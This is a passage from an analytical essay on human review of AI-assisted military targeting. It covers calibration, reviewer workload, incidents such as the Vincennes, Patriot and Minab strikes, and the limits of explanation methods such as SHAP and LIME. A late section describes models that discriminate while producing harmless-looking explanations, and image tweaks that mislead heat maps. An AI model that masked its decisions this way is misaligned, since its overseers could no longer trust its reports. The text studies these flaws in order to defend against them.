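The same program's flags deserve much more trust where targets are common. If 10 percent of the vehicles are true targets, 67 percent of its flags are correct, and if half of them are, 95 percent are correct.

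If a second sensor with the same error rates also flags the vehicle, the chance that the vehicle is a true target rises from 27 to about 87 percent. This figure holds only if the sensors make their mistakes independently. If drainpipes fool both cameras, or if both reports come from the same old database, the second flag adds little or nothing. The approver therefore needs to know where each piece of evidence came from.

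Confidence is calibrated when the stated probabilities match how often the system is right. Of 100 vehicles marked "30 percent", about 30 should turn out to be targets. Calibration is necessary but not enough. If 27 percent of flagged vehicles were targets, a program that marked every one "27 percent" would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help the approver tell one from another.

Calibration also depends on conditions. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and less than 30 percent in conditions such as bad weather. Current versions may do much better, but one overall figure would still mislead an approver on a foggy day. A less misleading display would show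 "In fog, about 1 in 4 flags like this has been correct", or state that nobody has measured accuracy in fog.

To produce such a figure, someone has to find out afterward what the flagged objects were. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) quotes him as saying that without such checks "you can't say whether your tools are making things better or worse." A force cannot calibrate its software if it investigates only the strikes that journalists ask about.

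### How much time review takes

During the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, the United States and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets with the help of Maven, according to O'Connor. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. Reviewing each one for three minutes would take 50 person-hours.

Reviewing 1,000 targets for three minutes each takes 50 person-hours, which is not much for a large headquarters. Just over two reviewers on duty around the clock could finish in a day. At half an hour per target, the work would take 500 person-hours, or about 21 reviewers on duty around the clock, which is still feasible for a major command. But if one commander has to approve every target, even three minutes each would take more than two days. The pace of a campaign is therefore weak evidence of the quality of review unless one also knows how many people shared the work and which of them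 could reject a target.

The number of targets struck is also different from the number of approvals given. A commander may approve 200 targets by signing one list, while a single target may need approval from an intelligence officer, a lawyer and a general. Some approved targets are not struck because the weather changes, and refused targets never appear in the total of targets struck. Approvals for the first day of a planned war may also date from weeks earlier. The Decoder, a technology news site, writes that Anthropic's Claude model, embedded in Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but that figure counts suggestions, not approvals or strikes.

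The first day was also unusually busy. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, an average of about one every four minutes. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators had very little time to review intelligence and that mistakes would follow. His judgment is informed, but testing it would require the command's records of who reviewed what and for how long.

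### The USS Vincennes, 1988

On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. Its crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter diving toward them and fired two missiles about seven minutes after the airliner's takeoff.

The basic facts are well established because the ship's Aegis combat system recorded what its sensors detected. The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the airliner was climbing steadily along a commercial air route and transmitting a civilian identification code. Yet some of the crew reported that it was descending. One operator also picked up a military code, probably from an aircraft on the ground at the airport Flight 655 had just left, and connected it with the airliner. The investigators attributed the false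 reports to stress and to the crew's expectation of an attack, which led the crew to fit new information to what they already believed. According to O'Connor, the later inquiries blamed human error by overwhelmed personnel.

The displays made these mistakes easier to make. The large screens in front of the captain showed the aircraft's position but not its altitude, which appeared as a number on smaller consoles. To learn whether the aircraft was climbing, someone had to read the number, wait, and read it again. The review of the incident recommended adding altitude to the large screens and considering a simple indication of "ascending" or "descending".

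The word "ascending" beside the aircraft's symbol might have changed the captain's decision, since it contradicted the most alarming report he was getting. Showing the operator that the military code came from the airport, not the approaching aircraft, could also have helped. But a climbing aircraft can still be hostile, and a crew that expected an attack might have explained the word away.

The crew needed to see the evidence against their own belief where they could not miss it. Aegis had the correct altitude, so an explanation of how the computer worked would not have helped them.

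### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

The computer made a mistake in both cases that Sharkey cites against the human veto. On March 23, 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. On April 2, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

Britain's board of inquiry found that the Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The classification rules covered missiles from all over the world and were so broad that a jet descending toward an airfield could satisfy them. The aircraft did not answer the battery's electronic request to identify itself. Its identification equipment had probably failed, and the battery had not loaded the codes for another identification mode. The Patriot crew believed they were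 under attack and had about a minute to decide. Their training had emphasized reacting quickly and trusting the system, but taught them little about spotting false alarms.

A panel of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later reached a similar conclusion about Patriot operations in general. It found that the system was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust its software. Feldman and colleagues also say that trust in the system contributed to these losses.

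The Tornado's symbol showed the battery crew what the computer had concluded. A few more words could have shown how weak that conclusion was: "Matches generic missile profile. Also matches aircraft landing. One identification mode not loaded." That takes about four seconds to read and might have persuaded the crew to wait, although waiting would have meant risking their own lives. The battery's communications equipment had not arrived, which also limited what the crew could learn from other units. The display could have shown this gap by warning that no other radar had confirmed the track.

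A confidence score would probably have made matters worse. If the program had calculated its confidence from the same broad rules, it could have displayed a high number beside the wrong label. Narrower rules, based on the missiles Iraq was known to have, could have prevented the false classification. People who consider reliability more important than explanation can cite this case as a good example.

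### The reported use of Lavender

Much less is certain about Lavender. In April 2024, the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published an investigation based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. According to these officers, Lavender used surveillance data to rate how likely each person in Gaza was to be a militant, and at one point marked as many as 37,000 people. Staff reportedly checked a sample of several hundred and found the marks correct about 90 percent of the time. The officers described spending around 20 seconds on a target before authorizing a strike, mainly to make sure the person was a man.

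The Israeli military disputed this account and denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definition and the military's own rules. Both sides thus agree that a system for combining intelligence about suspected militants existed, but disagree about whether it effectively selected people for attack. Nobody outside the military has been able to examine the software or its logs.

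If the reported figures are right, Lavender's 90 percent was the share of marked people whom the checkers considered correctly marked, whereas the 90 percent in the vehicle example was the share of true targets that the program flagged. Lavender's figure is closer to what an approver wants to know, but a 10 percent error rate across 37,000 people would still mean 3,700 people wrongly marked. The rate would also change if commanders lowered the score needed for a mark, which the officers said sometimes happened. A correct mark meant that someone had a link to a militant group, which does not by itself make a person a lawful target.

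Checking 37,000 people for 20 seconds each would take about 206 person-hours, and three minutes each would take 1,850. In either case, the errors reviewers catch depend on what they check. Confirming that the person is a man catches cases in which the software has marked a woman, but not those in which it has confused a man with a militant of the same name.

The officers described such mistakes, including cases where someone was using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. An approver who saw "Main evidence: this phone. Last confirmed user: unknown" would have had a reason to hold off and something obvious to check, which a score of 87 out of 100 would not have provided. Explaining a mark would not have changed the rules about how many bystanders an attack was allowed to kill, which the officers described as very permissive. The Israeli military rejected that description too.

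### The school at Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. In March, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 deaths. Just Security describes missile fragments consistent with the Tomahawk, which only the United States, among the countries in the conflict, is known to operate. US officials have confirmed American involvement to several news organizations.

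The Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation by November 26, according to O'Connor. Lawmakers had demanded them in July, as Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. Three days later, CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) cited three sources who said leaders had held off on ordering a standard intelligence review. Everything published about the cause therefore comes from leaks, outside inquiries or interviews.

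Most of these accounts describe old information about the building. According to a New York Times report on the preliminary findings, summarized by Human Rights Watch (2026), the school had once been part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, and US Central Command officers used outdated data to create the coordinates for the strike. Just Security traces the error to outdated target coding by the Defense Intelligence Agency.

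Some people apparently knew that the intelligence was outdated. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst had noted changes at the site years earlier, but that others missed the note and the computer systems did not communicate with each other. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report, based on three sources, that there were repeated warnings before the strike to re-verify outdated intelligence.

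The role of AI is the most disputed part. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's investigation found that AI-assisted targeting and outdated intelligence both contributed. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* supports Palantir. Its sources think the compound was probably a deliberate target, from a list that Central Command had built over decades, and that human reviewers would have checked the targets 24 to 48 hours before the attack. Even so, software may have helped move an old entry up the list. According to the Arms Control Association, senior officials said that the Pentagon used Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons, but this does not show what Maven did with this target.

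Anzalone (2026) writes in *UN Report*, an article on the news site Antiwar.com, that a UN fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had intentionally targeted the school building, and rejected the idea that missiles aimed at the base had hit it by accident. This conclusion is compatible with the reports of outdated data, because an officer can aim at a building on purpose while believing it is part of a base. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. According to Human Rights Watch, even an attack not aimed at children violates the law if the attacker failed to take feasible precautions.

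If the reports of old data are right, the approver needed to see a date and the evidence against the target. "Military use last confirmed" followed by a year long past would have given the approver reason to question the target, and the analyst's note, placed beside the coordinates, might have settled the question. Semafor's experts said that the site would have come off the list if anyone had identified it as a school, so showing the approver this information could well have changed the decision.

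An explanation of the software's reasoning might have made the mistake more convincing. Suppose a program had ranked the building highly because a database listed it as part of a naval base. The explanation "High priority: part of Revolutionary Guard naval base" would have been faithful, meaning that it reported what actually drove the output. But it would also have repeated the database's error and made it look as if a second source had confirmed it.

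If officials did ignore repeated warnings, one more warning on a screen would probably have done little. A stronger design would set an expiry date for the evidence of a building's military use. After that date, the system would block approval until someone checked the building's use again or a named officer overrode the block, and it would record any override. Applying this rule to a list that took decades to compile would take a lot of work, and a command in a hurry might extend every expiry date. The rule could be strictest for buildings in or near residential areas, where a change of use is more likely and more dangerous, and looser for runways.

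Lewis told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, "so they don't get them." Whoever writes the contract for the next version could ask for dated claims, linked notes and an automatic search for nearby schools, none of which requires a breakthrough in explaining neural networks.

### When silence counts as consent

In a system that attacks unless the operator vetoes the target, the attack goes ahead whenever the operator doesn't respond, whatever the reason. The operator may have checked the target and agreed, or may have been looking at another screen, waiting for a frozen display, or cut off by a broken radio link. If the system had to wait for the operator's approval, those failures would stop the attack.

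Suppose that ten planned attacks are mistakes, and the operator examines five of them in time and recognizes four as wrong. If attacks go ahead unless the operator vetoes them, six mistaken attacks proceed, including the five that nobody examined and the one that the operator misjudged. If each attack needs the operator's approval, only the misjudged one proceeds. A better explanation might help the operator catch that mistake, but it could not stop the five unexamined attacks under a veto.

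The argument reverses if ten missiles are flying toward a ship. An operator who must approve each defensive shot, and gets to only five in time, leaves the ship open to the other five. This is the strongest case for a veto instead of required approval, and it applies when waiting is likely to kill the people the system protects and its targets are almost always weapons. An attack on a house or a parked truck seldom meets either condition.

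Feldman and colleagues expect successful AI to push people gradually into the role of a "killswitch operator", who monitors a weapon that is always on. They advise designers to assume that once people hand over some control, they have handed over all of it. The F/A-18 shootdown shows how this can happen unintentionally. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about autonomous weapons, recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that the Patriot crew saw what looked like an incoming ballistic missile and were ordered to bring their launchers to ready. The crew thought this was a preparatory step, but the system was in automatic mode and fired as soon as the launchers were ready. A message such as "Ready = fire. Automatic mode is on" might have saved the pilot, even though it would not have explained the false missile track.

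An alert has to state what will happen if the operator does nothing and how long the operator has to prevent it. The countdown should end at the last moment when a stop command still works. For a weapon that nobody can recall, that moment is launch, not impact. The alert should also contain the stop control.

An operator with ten seconds to act can spend perhaps four of them reading, and people read about four words a second. That leaves room for an alert like "Firing at aircraft in 10 seconds. Climbing. On airline route. One radar only. STOP". The program has already acted on the evidence in favor, and the only action the operator can take is to stop it, so most of the words should go to the best reason for stopping. But an alert that listed only doubts could cause what Puscas calls under-trust and lead an operator to stop a shot at a real missile. If three radars agree, the alert should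 include that. It should also distinguish between finding no conflicting evidence and not having searched for any.

Ten seconds is too short to read a list of sources, a confidence score with its conditions, or an account of how the classifier works, so operators and commanders have to deal with those matters beforehand. Puscas describes practical control measures such as limits on the type of target and on the area in which a weapon may operate. Feldman and colleagues explain that on ships with Aegis, a board of officers and senior enlisted sailors reviews the coming mission and prepares packages of automatic behavior, which the captain can then activate. The board has time to read a long explanation of what the system tends to mistake for a missile, and it can require that near an airline route a person approve each engagement, rather than only have the chance to veto it.

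A designer could also make the weapon hold fire unless the operator keeps a control pressed during the countdown, so that a distracted or disconnected operator would stop the attack instead of permitting it. Some train cabs have a similar pedal, and the train brakes if the driver collapses and releases it. But a person can hold down a control without thinking, so the operator would still need the four-second explanation.

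## Choosing an explanation method and checking that it is faithful

Explanation methods are meant to show an approver what in the input led the program to call this truck a rocket launcher. Records can show how old an image is, but they cannot explain the program's result. Maathuis, in *On Explainable AI Solutions for Targeting in Cyber Military Operations*, wants an interface to explain why the program gave this result, why it did not give another, and when it will fail, but no single method covers all three questions.

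The explanation also has to be faithful. A photograph with the truck's tubes highlighted looks convincing whether or not the tubes affected the label. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Decision Support*, which describes a project funded through an Air Force partnership with MIT, states that "current explanation techniques tend to be untrustworthy."

### Heat maps

A heat map colors the parts of an image that most affected the model's score for a label. The simplest kind calculates, for each pixel, how much that score would change if the pixel became slightly brighter or darker. The operator might see the photograph with a bright patch over the truck bed.

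The map shows which part of the image led to the label. This is enough to catch a crude mistake, such as a model that responds to tire tracks in the snow beside the truck, but it does not show how the model interpreted that part of the image. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2018) gives the example of a dog photograph for which the map explaining "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map explaining "transverse flute". Similarly, a map that highlights a truck bed would fit "drainpipes" as well as "rocket launcher". A simple safeguard is to display the map for the second-best label too. If the two maps look alike, the approver cannot tell from them why the program preferred one label to the other.

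Measuring small changes can also mislead when the model's score is already near its maximum. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, gives the example of a model whose score is 1 − e^(−5x), where x is the strength of a single clue. As x goes from 0 to 1, the score rises from 0 to 0.993, so the clue accounts for the whole score. But the slope at x = 1 is only 0.034, so a map based on slopes would barely highlight the clue.

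A method called integrated gradients fixes this by adding up the slopes all the way from a reference image to the real one, which recovers the full 0.993. If the chosen reference is plain black, every black pixel gets exactly zero, including those in the dark mouths of launch tubes. Sarpong and Commey recommend a blurred or average image instead.

### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) works with any model, because it only needs to run the model and record the scores. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it. For a photograph, the method:

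1. divides the image into patches of similar pixels
2. makes many copies with random patches grayed out
3. runs the model on each copy
4. fits a simple formula that predicts the score by adding up one weight per patch

The formula only has to work near the original photograph, so copies that resemble the photograph count for more. LIME picks the weights that minimize the sum of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))², where f(z) is the model's score for copy z, g(z) is the formula's prediction, and π(z) is how close the copy is to the original. It also limits the number of patches in the formula, for example to ten. The operator sees those patches, and the display can show which raised the score and which lowered it.

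Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to examine a model that sorted online posts by whether they were about Christianity or atheism, with 94 percent accuracy. They found that it relied on words like "Posting", which has nothing to do with religion but appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, almost always in posts about atheism. A tester could find the same kind of flaw in a targeting model that recognizes launchers by, for example, a caption that a particular drone stamps on its video.

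LIME is less useful to someone approving a single target. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) shows that random sampling makes LIME's results uncertain, so two runs on the same truck may highlight different patches. Patches also can't show some reasons. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia photographs "retro" because of the color of the whole image. Explaining one image also took them about ten minutes. Computers are much faster now, but LIME still has to run the model many times for each target.

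### SHAP

SHAP divides a score among the inputs. It uses a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing a team's winnings among its members, and Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, developed it into a general method for explaining models. The idea is to give the model its inputs one at a time, note how much each one raises the score, and average the results over every possible order. For input *i*, the formula is:

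φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, and v(S) is the score when the model has only the inputs in the set S. The sum covers every set S that leaves out *i*. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before *i*.

Suppose a model has two inputs: A, long tubes on the truck bed, and B, a military radio signal nearby.

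| Inputs the model has | Score for "rocket launcher" |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 |
| A only | 0.5 |
| B only | 0.2 |
| Both | 0.9 |

A raises the score by 0.4 if it comes first, from 0.1 to 0.5, and by 0.7 if it comes after B, from 0.2 to 0.9. A receives the average, 0.55. B adds 0.1 when it comes first and 0.4 when it comes second, so it receives 0.25. Together they account for the whole rise of 0.8, and the operator sees a long bar for the tubes and a short one for the signal.

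Lundberg and Lee proved that SHAP's way of dividing a score among the inputs is the only one in which the shares add up to the score, missing inputs receive nothing, and an input's share never falls if the model changes so that the input contributes more. This is a good reason to prefer SHAP to an arbitrary division, but the proof is about the arithmetic of dividing the score, and an approver could easily read too much into the bars on a SHAP chart.

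The approver cannot tell from these values whether A is true or current. For example, the tubes receive 0.55 whether the photograph is an hour or a month old, and whether they are launch tubes or drainpipes.

SHAP values also don't give the score without A. An approver who learns that the tubes are drainpipes might subtract A's 0.55 from 0.9 and get 0.35, but the model's score without A is 0.2. The two inputs together add 0.3 more than the sum of what each adds alone. SHAP credits half of this extra 0.3 to each input, but removing either input removes all of it.

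Two bars can also look like two independent pieces of evidence, even if B is an analyst's report based on the same photograph as A.

SHAP values also depend on how "without A" is defined. Most models cannot run with an input missing, so SHAP software fills the gap with values from reference cases. The table above uses an ordinary truck as the reference. If the reference is instead a truck that already has tubes, the score starts at 0.5, and the contributions are 0 for A and 0.4 for B, even though the truck being scored and the model are the same. The screen should therefore name the comparison, for example "compared with an ordinary truck in this district".

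An exact calculation needs a score for every combination of inputs, and 20 inputs have more than a million combinations, so software usually estimates the shares from a sample of them. A fast exact method does exist for models built from decision trees.

### Counterfactuals, past cases and concepts

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the inputs that would have reversed the result. A search program changes the inputs until the result flips, then reports the smallest change it found. If the model above proposes a target whenever the score reaches 0.6, the screen could show, "Without the tubes, the score would be 0.2 and this would not be a proposed target." This is very useful to an approver, who can then check whether the tubes are really there.

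But removing the radio signal would also cancel the proposal, since the score would fall to 0.5. If the screen shows only the tubes, the approver will check only the tubes. The philosopher Emily Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, notes that different counterfactuals for the same decision can contradict one another, and that some search methods can produce different answers, which makes manipulation possible. The smallest change may also be physically meaningless, such as a slightly different shade of green on one door. Engineers can limit the search to changes that could really happen, and have the screen list every fact that, if changed on its own, would cancel the proposal.

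Another approach is to show similar past examples. The software compares the model's internal description of the new image with those of stored images and displays the closest matches. An approver might see, for example, that the five closest matches were two launchers and three pipe trucks, which neither a heat map nor a row of bars would show. The display is reliable only if somebody has confirmed what each stored object was and the search includes ordinary trucks as well as launchers. Images can also match for irrelevant reasons, such as the angle of the sun. Unless the model itself works by comparing cases, the matches are useful context but don't show what produced the label.

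Concept-based methods measure how a model's output depends on concepts that people choose, such as "launch tubes" or "snow". Engineers collect images with and without snow, find the pattern of activity inside the model that separates them, and measure how the score for "rocket launcher" changes when that pattern gets stronger. A tester can learn from this that snow makes the model more likely to identify a launcher. The method can only test concepts that someone thought of, and a pattern labeled "snow" may represent something that usually accompanies snow, such as flat light.

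Engineers can also build a model that identifies the concepts first and calculates the label only from them. An approver could then change "launch tubes" to "pipes" and watch the label change.

### Models simple enough to read

Rudin argues that people making high-stakes decisions should use models they can read instead of explaining opaque ones. A readable targeting model might be a points system that adds three points for tubes and two for a military radio signal, subtracts four if the truck unloaded pipes this week, and proposes the truck as a target at five points. The operator sees the whole calculation, so there is no separate explanation that could be unfaithful.

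She writes that explanations of opaque models "must be wrong", because an explanation that matched the model everywhere would be the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 percent of the time is wrong in the other 10 percent of cases, and the user cannot tell which cases those are.

Opaque models are also hard to combine with outside knowledge. COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, does not consider the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. An approver could also not realize that a targeting score leaves out a school next to the target. Complex models are also more prone to data-entry errors. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries per person, and if 1 percent of entries contain a typing error, about 73 percent of people will have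 at least one error.

Rudin argues that, contrary to the usual objection, readable models are often as accurate as others when the data consist of meaningful entries, such as ages and dates. A model with three rules, based on age and past crimes, predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS did. When she helped predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 percent, and her team improved the predictions more by reading the results and correcting the data. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) suggests that this happens because many models may fit the same data about equally well, so engineers can look for a readable one among them.

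Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025) reply in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* that approximate explanations are still worth having. They argue that human experts often give reasons that don't match how they reached a judgment, and people rely on them anyway. They also cite experiments in which approximate explanations helped users predict what a model would do.

Emily Sullivan compares explanations to idealizations in science. The ideal gas law falsely assumes that gas particles do not interact, but the error hardly matters at low pressure and high temperature. In her view, a simplification deceives people only if it distorts something that makes a difference to the result. She finds that counterfactuals and feature-importance methods such as LIME and SHAP often fail this standard. Her argument shows that a false explanation can still be a good one, but it does little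 to support current methods.

Rudin's argument proves that an explanation simpler than the model will be wrong for some inputs, but those might be images that no drone will ever take, so the explanation for a particular truck could still be right. Her point that the user cannot tell whether it is right is harder to answer, and it makes whoever fields the system responsible for testing the explanations.

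The choice should depend on the data. Rudin's evidence is strongest for scores computed from records, such as phone contacts and past movements. Lavender's reported ratings of people were of this kind. Anyone who wants an opaque model for such a task should have to show that a readable one does worse. Rudin accepts, however, that deep networks have brought major gains in recognizing objects in photographs. Researchers are trying to make those networks more readable. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, describes an image classifier built so that people can trace a label to particular patches of the image.

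A sensible compromise is to use a neural network to detect tubes and wheels in the photograph, and a readable points system to combine those detections with dates, maps and reports. Readable models can still be wrong, for instance if some of the points come from an outdated database entry.

### Showing how sure the program is

None of these methods gives the chance that a label is right. A model's raw score is not a reliable measure of it either, because modern neural networks produce uncalibrated probabilities, as Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025) note in *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*. To calibrate them, engineers group past labels by score and count how many in each group were right. If the model labeled 200 vehicles as launchers with a score of about 0.9 and 110 of them were launchers, the screen should show 55 percent for the next vehicle with that label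 and score.

Conformal prediction replaces the single label with a set of possible labels, and guarantees how often the set will contain the right one. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain the procedure. For an error rate of 10 percent, engineers:

1. set aside, say, 500 images that the model never saw in training and whose contents someone has confirmed
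2. calculate, for each image, 1 minus the score that the model gave the correct label
3. sort the 500 results and take the 451st smallest, which might be 0.85
4. list, for each new image, every label that scores at least 1 − 0.85, or 0.15

Suppose the truck scores 0.62 for "rocket launcher", 0.24 for "pipe truck" and 0.09 for "crane". The screen would then show "rocket launcher or pipe truck", so the approver would immediately see the main alternative. Harder images produce longer lists. The guarantee holds even if the model is bad, but a bad model's lists will be too long to be useful.

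An approver may overestimate the guarantee, because it covers only the average over all images. In the district with 10 launchers and 2,000 ordinary trucks, the program could answer only "rocket launcher" for all 10 launchers and for 100 of the trucks. If it made no other mistakes, its error rate would be about 5 percent, well within the guarantee, yet 100 of those 110 answers would be wrong. Angelopoulos and Bates describe versions that calibrate each label or group separately, but these need enough confirmed images of every kind, and confirmed launchers may be scarce.

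The guarantee also assumes that new images come from the same conditions as the calibration images. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, Lee (2026) tested what happens when conditions change, using eight supply-chain prediction tasks from the COVID-19 pandemic. Lee trained the models on data from before February 2020, calibrated them on the next few months, and tested them on data from after July. The target was for 90 percent of the sets to contain the right answer, but in the test period the figure ranged from 12 to 100 percent, depending on the task.

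The worst failures came from models that depended heavily on one input. Standard tools for detecting changes in data flagged changes in all eight tasks, so they could not identify which ones would fail. A model that identifies launchers mostly by their visible tubes could fail in the same way once the enemy covers the tubes with tarpaulins.

Deliberate deception is worse than ordinary change because the enemy can look for the inputs that do the most damage. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski show that altering an image too slightly for a person to notice can drastically reduce how often the set contains the right label. They and others have developed versions of the method whose guarantee holds under any alteration up to a fixed size, but these produce larger sets. Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, found that including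 simulated attacks in the calibration can keep the share of sets containing the right label near its target over a range of attack strengths. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) proves a guarantee against random disturbances but expressly excludes optimized attacks. A guarantee limited to slight alterations of an image would not cover a plywood launcher.

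The prediction set also has to be turned into a decision, which *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) treats as a separate problem. A cautious rule for targeting would count any set containing a civilian object as doubt and hold the target for another look. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) reports that prediction sets have helped people decide in several experiments, but the methods have had less effect in practice.

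### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

One way to test an explanation method is to break the model and see whether the explanations change. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced the learned settings of image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer. A model full of random numbers has learned nothing, so its heat maps should look very different. Maps from simple gradients and from Grad-CAM, a popular method, did change. Maps from guided backpropagation stayed almost the same and resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without any training.

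The researchers also trained models on shuffled labels, which the models could only memorize, and some of the maps still looked plausible. Looking at a few attractive examples is therefore a poor way to choose a method, because even an edge detector would outline a truck's tubes clearly without using the model.

Passing these tests does not prove that a method is faithful, and whether a method fails depends partly on the test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that results vary with the task and the images, and that guided backpropagation passed a modified version of the tests. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied the tests to models that find objects in a larger scene, which is closer to what targeting software does. A program office should run the tests on its own model and images.

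Deletion tests check individual explanations. If an explanation ranks the tubes first, removing the tubes should lower the score sharply. A related test keeps only the tubes and checks whether the score stays high. The two tests can disagree, for example on a truck that has tubes and a military radio signal but is parked at a building site, where the tubes are more likely to be drainpipes.

| Inputs the model has | Score for "rocket launcher" |
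|---|---|
| Tubes, signal and building site | 0.8 |
| All but the tubes | 0.4 |
| All but the signal | 0.2 |
| Tubes only | 0.7 |
| Signal only | 0.45 |

The main reason is the tubes in one explanation and the signal in another. Keeping only one input favors the tubes, because the score is 0.7 with the tubes alone and 0.45 with the signal alone. But removing one input favors the signal, because the score falls by 0.6 without the signal and by 0.4 without the tubes.

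*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that such reversals can occur between these two tests, and between each of them and a third, which measures how well an explanation predicts the effect of many different changes to the input. The paper concludes that testers have to justify their choice of test by the purpose of the explanation, and gives the example of the notice that American lenders must send to applicants they reject. An approver has to know which fact to verify, because the case for a launcher fails if the signal is a mistake. The removal test therefore seems the better choice here.

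Suppliers may quote a single figure for faithfulness, such as the score from −1 to 1 used in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026). A buyer can't tell much from such a figure without knowing which test produced it.

Deletion can also mislead because a photograph with a gray hole in it is unlike anything in the model's training data. The score may fall because the image is strange, not because the tubes mattered. Some researchers retrain the model on images with the highlighted parts missing and compare its accuracy with that of a model trained with random parts missing. This takes a lot of compute, and it tests a new model instead of the one in the field. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) suggests preparing for the test during training. It counts an explanation as faithful only if the explanation correctly predicts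 the effect of a change and the model has been trained on inputs changed in that way.

Recent results for SHAP are mixed. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) used it to rank 116 features inside a language model, then altered the features to measure their real effects. SHAP's importance values had a correlation of about 0.26 with the size of those effects, where 1 would be a perfect match. For the direction of the effects, the correlation was about zero. A targeting model is a different kind of system, but if SHAP failed the same way there, it would be of little use to an approver, who could not tell whether a clue counted for or against a target.

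A stability test checks whether the explanation stays much the same when the input is changed slightly or the method is run again on the same input. It detects LIME runs that highlight different patches each time. Passing the test does not show that an explanation is faithful, since a map that always highlighted the center of the image would also pass.

Engineers can test an explanation method by planting a clue in the training data, so that they know what the explanation should show. Researchers have done this with text by adding a telltale word, confirming that the model used it, and checking whether the explanation ranked it near the top. For targeting, engineers could train a copy of the model after adding a small white dot to the corner of every training photograph that shows a launcher. If the model relies on the dot but the method highlights the launch tubes instead, approvers should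 not be given its explanations.

Explanation methods often disagree about the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the typical correlation between their rankings was below 0.5. They point out that much of the disagreement arises because methods use different references or measure different things, so it does not show that any of them is wrong. Showing an approver three conflicting heat maps would only confuse them. Engineers should settle on one method before fielding the system and record the reference it uses.

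### Explanations that look innocent

People can also manipulate explanations. Sarpong and Commey describe experiments in which a model discriminated on real cases while LIME and SHAP produced harmless-looking explanations of its decisions. In other experiments, barely visible changes to an image altered the heat map but not the label. A supplier might use the first kind of manipulation to pass a review, and an enemy might use the second to make operators distrust a correct label.

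An explanation that reveals no problems is therefore weak evidence that a model is sound, especially if it comes from the supplier. Buyers need enough access to run their own tests, and they should keep some test cases secret from the supplier. A readable model has an advantage because it has no separate explanation to tamper with, though someone could still falsify its inputs.

### Matching methods to questions

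| Operator's question | Method | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Where in the image did the label come from? | Heat map | Does the map change when testers randomize the model? |
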